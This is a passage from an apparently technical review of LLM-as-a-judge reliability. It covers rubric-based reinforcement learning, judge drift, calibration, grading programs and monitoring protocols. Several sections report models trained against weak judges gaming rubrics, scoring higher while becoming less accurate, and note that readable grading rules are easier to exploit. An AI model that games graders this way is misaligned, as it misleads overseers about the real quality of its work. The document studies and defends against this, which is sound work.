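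Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence on test questions outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, regraded the model's answers every 20 steps. On difficult medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On research questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

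The size of the gap alone proves little, because Sonnet may be a harsher judge. But a constant difference in harshness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The paper acknowledges that Sonnet's errors could have changed as the answers changed, which this comparison can't rule out.

The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't rely on any one criterion being rewarded every time. All answers to the same question are scored with the same shortened rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. The paper describes this as a one-line change to the reward code, and a reviewer can work out how often a criterion will be missing. The method is weaker when criteria overlap. If three nearly identical criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are missing in only 12.5% of steps, so a second version groups similar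 criteria and drops them together.

| Average over steps 400–600, largest model | Full rubric | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's score, medical | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Sonnet's score, research questions | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap between the judges, medical | 40.3 | 38.4 |
| Gap between the judges, research questions | 37.2 | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria slows the decline but doesn't prevent it, and barely raises the best score reached on medical questions, from 31.2 to 31.5. A team that could afford the stronger judge might do about as well by stopping training when the score peaks. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a way to find the peak without the stronger judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely the same model is to write those answers without the rubric. In their four training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak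 in the panel's score.

### Finding and repairing faulty criteria

The older method of training on human preferences uses a scalar reward model, a network that takes an answer and returns a single number. If such a model overrates long answers, its developers must collect more data and retrain it, or adjust its output with other code, because it has no text they can correct. A team can read a rubric, and a judge that grades each criterion separately leaves a record of where it went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort 53,447 errors by type only because each belonged to a particular criterion. About a third, the largest group, involved criteria that required two things when the answer had only one. A natural fix is to edit the rubric and split such a criterion in two, though someone would then have to test whether it helps.

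The same study found another fault, which a weak judge doesn't explain. Even when the model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B, strong judges preferred its answers when they used the rubrics but preferred the untrained model's when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Judges without a rubric are also biased, and several current judges mark down padding, so length may explain part of their preference for the untrained model. But a reader could have seen the risk in the rubrics, because they have only positive weights, so a false or irrelevant statement doesn't lower the score unless a criterion specifically requires its absence.

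*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides an even clearer case of a visible fault. The study asked language models to write grading rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question demanded a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no trials of prevention. A rubric by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer that no estimate was possible scored 36. Any doctor who read the rubric could have seen that a lack of trials doesn't make the probability zero.

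Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such tasks. Depending on the model, between 8% and 26% of the rubrics gave a dishonest answer at least as many points as an honest one. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the best model's rubrics failed 36% of the time, but rubrics that correctly reflected what the evidence allowed never failed. This is good evidence that correcting a rubric's text can fix the judge's scoring. Adding a warning to the prompt that generates the rubrics didn't eliminate these failures, so someone has to correct the rubrics directly.

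The comparison somewhat favours the corrected rubrics, because they follow the same lists of permitted and forbidden claims that Qin and colleagues used to identify dishonest answers. The failure rates also depend on the model that checks the answers against those lists. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, three configurations of this checker gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67%.

Reading every rubric also takes a lot of work. The medical training set used by Mahmoud and colleagues has 12,519 questions, each with its own rubric, so one person spending two minutes on each rubric would need more than 400 hours. A team can reduce this work by having a stronger judge regrade a sample of recent answers, then starting with the criteria on which the two judges disagree most.

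## Which parts of a judge can be read and which must be tested

Most of a judge's files are ordinary code that a colleague can review by reading. The model can't be reviewed this way, and it limits what a reviewer can learn from reading the rubric, because the rubric affects scores only through the model. The table separates what a reviewer can settle by reading from what needs test results.

| Part | Reading establishes | Only running it establishes | Record the reviewer needs |
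|---|---|---|---|
| Template | The exact words the model will receive | Whether the model follows them | Full text, with a reason for each edit |
| Item assembly | Which answer comes first, and what the code removes | Whether order, length or tone still changes verdicts | Saved prompts, as sent |
| Rubric | Whether the criteria are sensible and consistent | How strictly the model applies them, and to which answers | Human-scored examples with old and new scores |
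| Model | Its name and version, or the hash of its files | How it grades | Test results for this version with this rubric |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, seed and length limit | How often verdicts repeat | The settings the service accepted, and repeat runs |
| Parser | What the code does with any given reply | How often the model sends awkward replies | Raw replies, with counts of repairs and failures |
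| Score arithmetic | Weights, ties, missing scores and pass marks | Nothing more, once the team has the model's scores | Individual scores before any averaging |

The parser in the essay study by Sunkavalli shows how the middle columns differ. The exam awards points in steps of 40, but a judge sometimes returned an illegal score such as 100. The code rounded such scores to the nearest legal value, with ties rounded down, so 100 became 80. A reviewer can tell from the code that this rule slightly favours low scores, but needs the replies to see how often it applied. Sunkavalli saved every reply, so anyone who dislikes the rule can recompute the results without paying for new calls.

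### Moving judgement into code

A team can make more of a judge reviewable by giving the model smaller decisions. The model decides only whether an answer meets each of several narrow criteria, and code combines the verdicts using fixed weights, as in rubric-based reinforcement learning. The mean score is then the weighted average of the criteria's pass rates.

Suppose a rubric for medical answers has four criteria of equal weight, and the judge accepts 90%, 80%, 70% and 40% of the answers on them. The mean score is 0.70. A doctor proposes tripling the weight of the last criterion, which asks whether the answer mentions drug interactions. A reviewer can calculate from the saved verdicts that the mean will drop to 0.60. Nobody could have calculated the effect of v2-strict this way, and Li learned it only by rescoring the answers.

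The model's verdicts may still be wrong. If people check the answers and find that only 30% mention interactions, the model's error added 0.025 to the mean under the old weights and adds 0.05 under the new ones. The edit is easy to read, but it doubles the effect of the error, and a reviewer can account for this only if someone has measured the error.

A more radical approach takes the model out of routine grading. A language model writes a grading program once, and that program, which people can read, then grades every answer. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) introduced one such system, PAJAMA. Its programs improved consistency by 15.83% and reduced biased responses by 23.7% compared with a judge based on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model.

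Huang and colleagues also report that a model trained on the programs' verdicts beat an LLM judge on a hard set of chat comparisons, by 2.19% with one dataset and 8.67% with another, at about a thousandth of the cost. Like the LLM judge, the trained model is learned and opaque, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the readable programs are equally accurate.

The best evidence for programs as judges comes from search engines. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a language model writes programs for each search topic, and the programs label how relevant documents are to it. On three years of a standard test collection, the programs agreed with human assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. Researchers use such labels to rank search systems, and the programs' labels gave rankings close to those from the human labels, with a Kendall's $\tau$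 of 0.87 to 0.94. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders so, ignoring ties, the rankings disagreed on 3% to 6.5% of pairs of systems.

Writing the programs costs less than $0.50 per topic, however many documents they label. At the price Li estimates for a call to a strong judge, $0.50 buys about 320 verdicts, so programs save money mainly on topics with more documents than that. They would not be worth the cost for a chatbot whose users ask a different question every time, unless one program could serve many questions. The paper leaves programs that cover several topics to future work.

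### What grading programs miss

Relevance suits a program unusually well, because a relevant document often shares words with the query. Other qualities are harder to put into code. *Codifying the Judge* (2026), the successor to the PAJAMA paper, gives logical coherence as an example of a criterion that a program can grade. The program can compare the words in different parts of an answer, using the cosine similarity of their word counts:

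$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

"The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" share four words, so their cosine similarity is $4/(2\sqrt5)$, or 0.89. "The bridge is safe" and "Engineers inspected every cable last week" share none, so their similarity is 0. A rule that treated similarity as coherence would score the contradiction higher than the sensible pair. A reviewer can find this fault by hand, which gives the rule a real advantage over an LLM judge. But finding the fault doesn't provide a better rule, and a program that reliably recognised contradictions would need much of what a language model has learned.

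Some grading programs themselves call learned models. *CARE* (2026) combined 30 grading programs with ten LLM judges, and its instructions for writing the programs allow them to call specialised third-party models. If a program calls such a model to measure whether an answer matches the question in meaning, a reviewer can read the call but can't tell from the code why the model gave its result.

Another program grades readability, using measures such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which depends only on sentence length and syllables per word. Cutting the average sentence from 20 words to 10 lowers the grade by 3.9 school years, whether or not the text becomes clearer. A model trained against this score would quickly learn to write short sentences. Readable rules are also easier to exploit on purpose, since an author can see which words the program counts. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*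 leaves tests against keyword stuffing to future work.

PAJAMA's newer version combines several programs into one verdict and sends uncertain cases to an LLM judge. This is sensible and saves money, but the uncertain cases are probably the ones that need the most judgement, so the LLM still produces the verdicts that reviewers would find hardest to check.

Someone also has to read the programs. A language model wrote all the conditions and keyword lists in the CARE programs, and *Codifying the Judge* suggests that coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code could inspect and refine the judging code. If one agent writes a program and another approves it, no person has reviewed the code, even though a person could.

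### An audit before the new version takes over

Tests have to replace reading for everything the model still decides. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, which a team runs before a new judge version scores anything important. The old and new versions both score the anchor set, and the team then asks three questions in a fixed order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
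| Can the new judge still tell items apart? | More than half of its scores are identical, or its scores for sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold it |
| Has the order of the items changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's rankings agree on a second run | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the scale moved? | More than 10% of the anchors land on the other side of the selection threshold | Calibrate the scores |

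The order matters because each action works only if the earlier problems are absent. Calibration, for example, can't separate items with identical scores or restore a changed ranking.

Using two warning signs for the first question is important. Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, but its gap between sound and flawed anchors was 0.24, only just below the limit of 0.30. When Zhang and Yang repeatedly resampled their anchors, the gap fell below the limit only 51% of the time, so a team that relied on the gap alone would have had about an even chance of approving the broken judge.

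The second question is less settled. By the rule in the table, all three version changes in the study altered the order. Even for Qwen, Kendall's $\tau$ between the old and new versions' rankings was 0.61, lower than between two runs of either version. A team following the rule strictly would then rescore everything, but Zhang and Yang treat the Qwen change as mainly one of scale and use it to demonstrate calibration. The thresholds they describe for their simulated decisions cover only the first and third questions, so a team adopting the audit has to decide for itself how much reordering to accept.

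Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds by convention and wrote them down formally after they had seen some of the data. They then froze the thresholds and tried the audit on two new pairs of hosted models. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, six of the 48 anchor proposals (12.5%) crossed the selection threshold. If only four had crossed (8.3%), the audit would not have called for calibration. Zhang and Yang advise checking such close results on a larger sample. When they did so for this pair, 33% of the proposals crossed, and calibration reduced that to 19%.

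Anchors can also overstate a shift. Gemma's mean shifted almost three times as much on the anchors as on the larger pool. The anchor set deliberately contains clearly sound and clearly flawed proposals, which helps detect a collapsed scale but makes the set unrepresentative of ordinary submissions.

### What calibration can repair

Sunkavalli tested calibration on essay scores. The simplest method has a judge score $n$ essays that already have human scores, then subtracts its average error on those essays from every later score:

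$$s' = s-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-h_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the judge's score for anchor essay $i$ and $h_i$ is the human score. On essays outside the anchor set, the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) averaged 191 points out of 1,000 without calibration. It dropped to 167 with ten anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Ten essays therefore gave most of the benefit, and the remaining error came mainly from disagreements about particular essays.

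The effect on the pass mark was larger. For Nova Lite, the worst case, calibration on 100 essays cut the share of all essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so 26% still got the wrong result. Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the study should decide passes and fails unassisted. For comparison, when two trained raters scored a set of English essays, 4% of the essays failed with the first rater but passed with the second.

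Calibration works better on averages. After the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, it removed almost all of the apparent 133-point drop. A team that calibrated once, on a sample of 100 essays, could expect to be within 13 points of the right average 95% of the time.

A more flexible formula isn't necessarily better. Zhang and Yang fitted a line to the Gemma judges' scores for 24 anchors, to convert old scores into new ones:

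$$s_{\text{new}} \approx 2.5\,s_{\text{old}} - 11.67.$$

The old judge had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, which gave little information about how steep the line should be. The formula converts an old score of 4 to −1.67. On proposals outside the anchor set, it turned a difference in means of 0.06 standard deviations into one of 0.74. A reviewer could have found this danger by reading the anchor scores, without rerunning the judge. Anchors need to cover the range of scores the team wants to convert.

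A calibration also applies only to one rubric and one kind of material. When Sunkavalli replaced the five essay scores with a single overall score, the judges' severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations on the same essays. Editing the rubric can therefore invalidate a calibration even if the model doesn't change.

### Monitoring with twenty essays

After deployment, the team has to detect unannounced new versions. Sunkavalli's monitor compares scores for the same essays before and after a possible change, so the large differences in quality between essays don't affect the comparison. With 20 essays, the monitor detected each of the four larger version shifts at least 86% of the time and raised a false alarm in 4% to 6% of comparisons without a change.

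The monitor missed the smallest shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, because 20 essays were too few to distinguish it reliably from noise. If the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $m$ changes has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt m$. The smallest $\sigma$ in the study was 47 points, which gives a standard error of 10.5 with 20 essays, so a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors. With 100 essays the standard error is 4.7, and the monitor detected the shift 99% of the time. A team should therefore choose the number of essays based on the smallest shift that would matter to it.

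Tracking the judge's agreement with human scores also works, but less efficiently. It detected the 133-point drop 77% of the time with 20 essays, and it doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient.

### Has the judge changed, or the chatbot?

A fall in a chatbot's scores may mean that the chatbot got worse or that the judge became stricter. Li separates the two by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of old, human-labeled answers. Changes to the chatbot can't affect these answers, so if the judge's scores for them move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed.

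| | Scores for old answers stay the same | Scores for old answers move |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for new answers stay the same | No sign of a change | The judge changed |
| Scores for new answers fall | The chatbot probably got worse | The judge changed, and the chatbot may have too |

A monitor that repeats a test after every new score will eventually raise a false alarm, even if each test has only a 5% chance of one. Li ran this kind of repeated test, which the paper describes as the usual industry practice, on simulated streams in which nothing changed, and it raised an alarm in 75% of them.

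Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Each time the judge rescores an old answer, the wealth is multiplied by

$$1+\lambda_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is how far the gap between judge and human has moved from its original average, in the direction of the bet, and $\lambda_i$ is the stake, which the software sets before it sees the score. If the judge hasn't changed, $d_i$ averages zero and the wealth has no tendency to grow. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 100 to 1 in 100, however often anyone looks. Li runs ten bets, for harsher and more lenient scoring on each of five criteria, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

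The monitor must also detect a change in the judge quickly, because a stricter judge lowers the scores of new answers too. If the alarm from the new answers comes first, the team will blame the chatbot. Li therefore adds a waiting period, during which an alarm from the old answers can still overrule the first one. With only 50 old answers, and one rescored for every 20 new ones, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 simulated runs in which only the judge had changed. With 200 old answers, one rescored for every five new ones, and a waiting period of 300 items, it correctly identified the switch to v2-strict in 110 of 120 runs. On Reddit summaries, where the strict prompt lowers scores more, it did so in all 120.

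In half of those runs, the chatbot had got worse too, but the correct verdict was still "judge" because a changed judge can't provide good evidence about the chatbot. After that verdict, the team knows it must recalibrate the judge but doesn't yet know whether the chatbot has also got worse. When only the chatbot had changed, the monitor identified this in 41 of 60 runs, missed it in 17 and blamed the judge in two.

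This setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. A cheap judge scores everything, which takes 12.5% of the full cost. The strong judge scores 30% of the new answers, and rescoring the old ones adds roughly another 20%. A version at 21% of the cost misses most of the chatbot's real declines.

Li's method detects changes from a starting point, so it will not flag a judge that was biased from the beginning and stays equally biased. Because it pools the old answers from all topics, it is also slow to detect a change limited to one topic, such as programming. The human labels can become outdated too. If a company decides that short answers are now better, its old labels no longer match its standard, and people must label the set again.

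### A minimum protocol

Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before a team starts using a judge:

1. Report agreement with human labels after correcting for chance, using Cohen's $\kappa$ or a similar measure.
2. Send each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at a temperature of zero, with stored replies switched off.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one with objectively correct answers.
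5. If repeat agreement exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The first step guards against a judge that looks accurate because one label is common. If 85% of answers deserve a pass, a judge that passes everything agrees with the human labels 85% of the time. Cohen's $\kappa$ compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

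$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.85, and $\kappa$ is 0.

Norman and colleagues found very large gaps between percentage agreement and $\kappa$. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human labels on 84.9% of MT-Bench, but its $\kappa$ was only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. With three equally common labels, chance agreement would be one third and $\kappa$ would be 0.77. A $\kappa$ of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 69%. The 84.9% excludes pairs that humans called ties, while $\kappa$ apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from the judge's difficulty with ties. Reporting $\kappa$ is still good advice, provided a team calculates both figures on the same items.

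The fourth step has strong support. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence of how well a judge will do on another kind of task.

The protocol is a reasonable minimum, but it misses many possible failures. It doesn't test the effects of rewording the prompt or changing the model, and it can miss a judge that has no overall position bias but reverses many individual verdicts when the answers swap places. The limit of 0.10 is also generous, since without ties it allows the answer in one position to win 60% of the time.

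### Cases the tests did not include

A judge that passes every test can still make serious mistakes. If it makes none on $n$ randomly chosen items, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of serious mistakes is roughly $3/n$. With 200 items, that is 1.5%, or up to 1,500 serious mistakes in 100,000 verdicts. The calculation assumes that future items resemble the tested ones, which isn't true when someone is training a model to get higher scores from the judge.

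Teams can reduce this risk by having people check the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Ba and colleagues give each verdict by a panel of judges a risk score based on three signs of trouble. The first is that the panel has no clear preference. The second is that individual judges are unsure or depart from what the rest of the panel would predict. The third is that the verdict is sensitive to swapped answers or a changed rubric. The method ranks each sign against other items, from 0 to 1, and combines the ranks $z$ as

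$$\text{risk}=1-\big[(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\big]^{1/3}.$$

If any of the three signs is at its maximum, the risk is 1. The calculation doesn't use human labels, but it needs the probabilities the judges assign to their verdicts, which many providers don't reveal.

On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the panel's majority was wrong 34.3% of the time overall and 19.5% of the time in the half with the lowest risk scores. It was therefore wrong about 49% of the time in the other half, about the same as a coin toss. People who reviewed that half and corrected every mistake would remove about 72% of all the errors. The improvement over simpler methods is modest, since sorting the verdicts by the best of the four alternatives left an error rate of 22.2% in the safer half.

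### Software of unknown provenance

Engineers in other fields have rules for using software they can't fully inspect. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, has a category called software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. It covers existing software not developed for the device, such as a general-purpose operating system, and older software without adequate records of its development.

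A manufacturer may use software of unknown provenance (SOUP), but must record its name, maker and exact version. If a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must also specify what the device needs the SOUP to do, list the hardware and software it requires, and check published lists of its known faults. The maintenance plan must cover upgrades and the possibility that the SOUP becomes obsolete.

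A judge's model fits this category fairly well. For v1, a team could record the dated model version and require that the mean score on 200 human-labelled answers stay within 0.05 of its starting value. It could also require that no score account for more than half of the results, and name a replacement in case the provider withdraws the model. A reviewer can read all of these requirements and check the test results against them without understanding the weights.

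The comparison is weaker for known faults. A bug in a software library usually affects everyone who uses the same function in the same way, so a public list is helpful. Mistral 3.2's collapse appeared with research proposals but not with Python code, and rephrasing the rubric partly fixed it. No provider could list such faults for every rubric its customers might write, so each team has to keep its own list.

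SOUP (software of unknown provenance) also covers software whose development records are missing, so an open-source library can count as SOUP even though anyone can read its code. The team wrote the judge prompt and has its full history, so the prompt isn't SOUP, but its effect depends on a model that is. Test results therefore apply only to one prompt with one model version, and the team has to rerun the tests when either changes.
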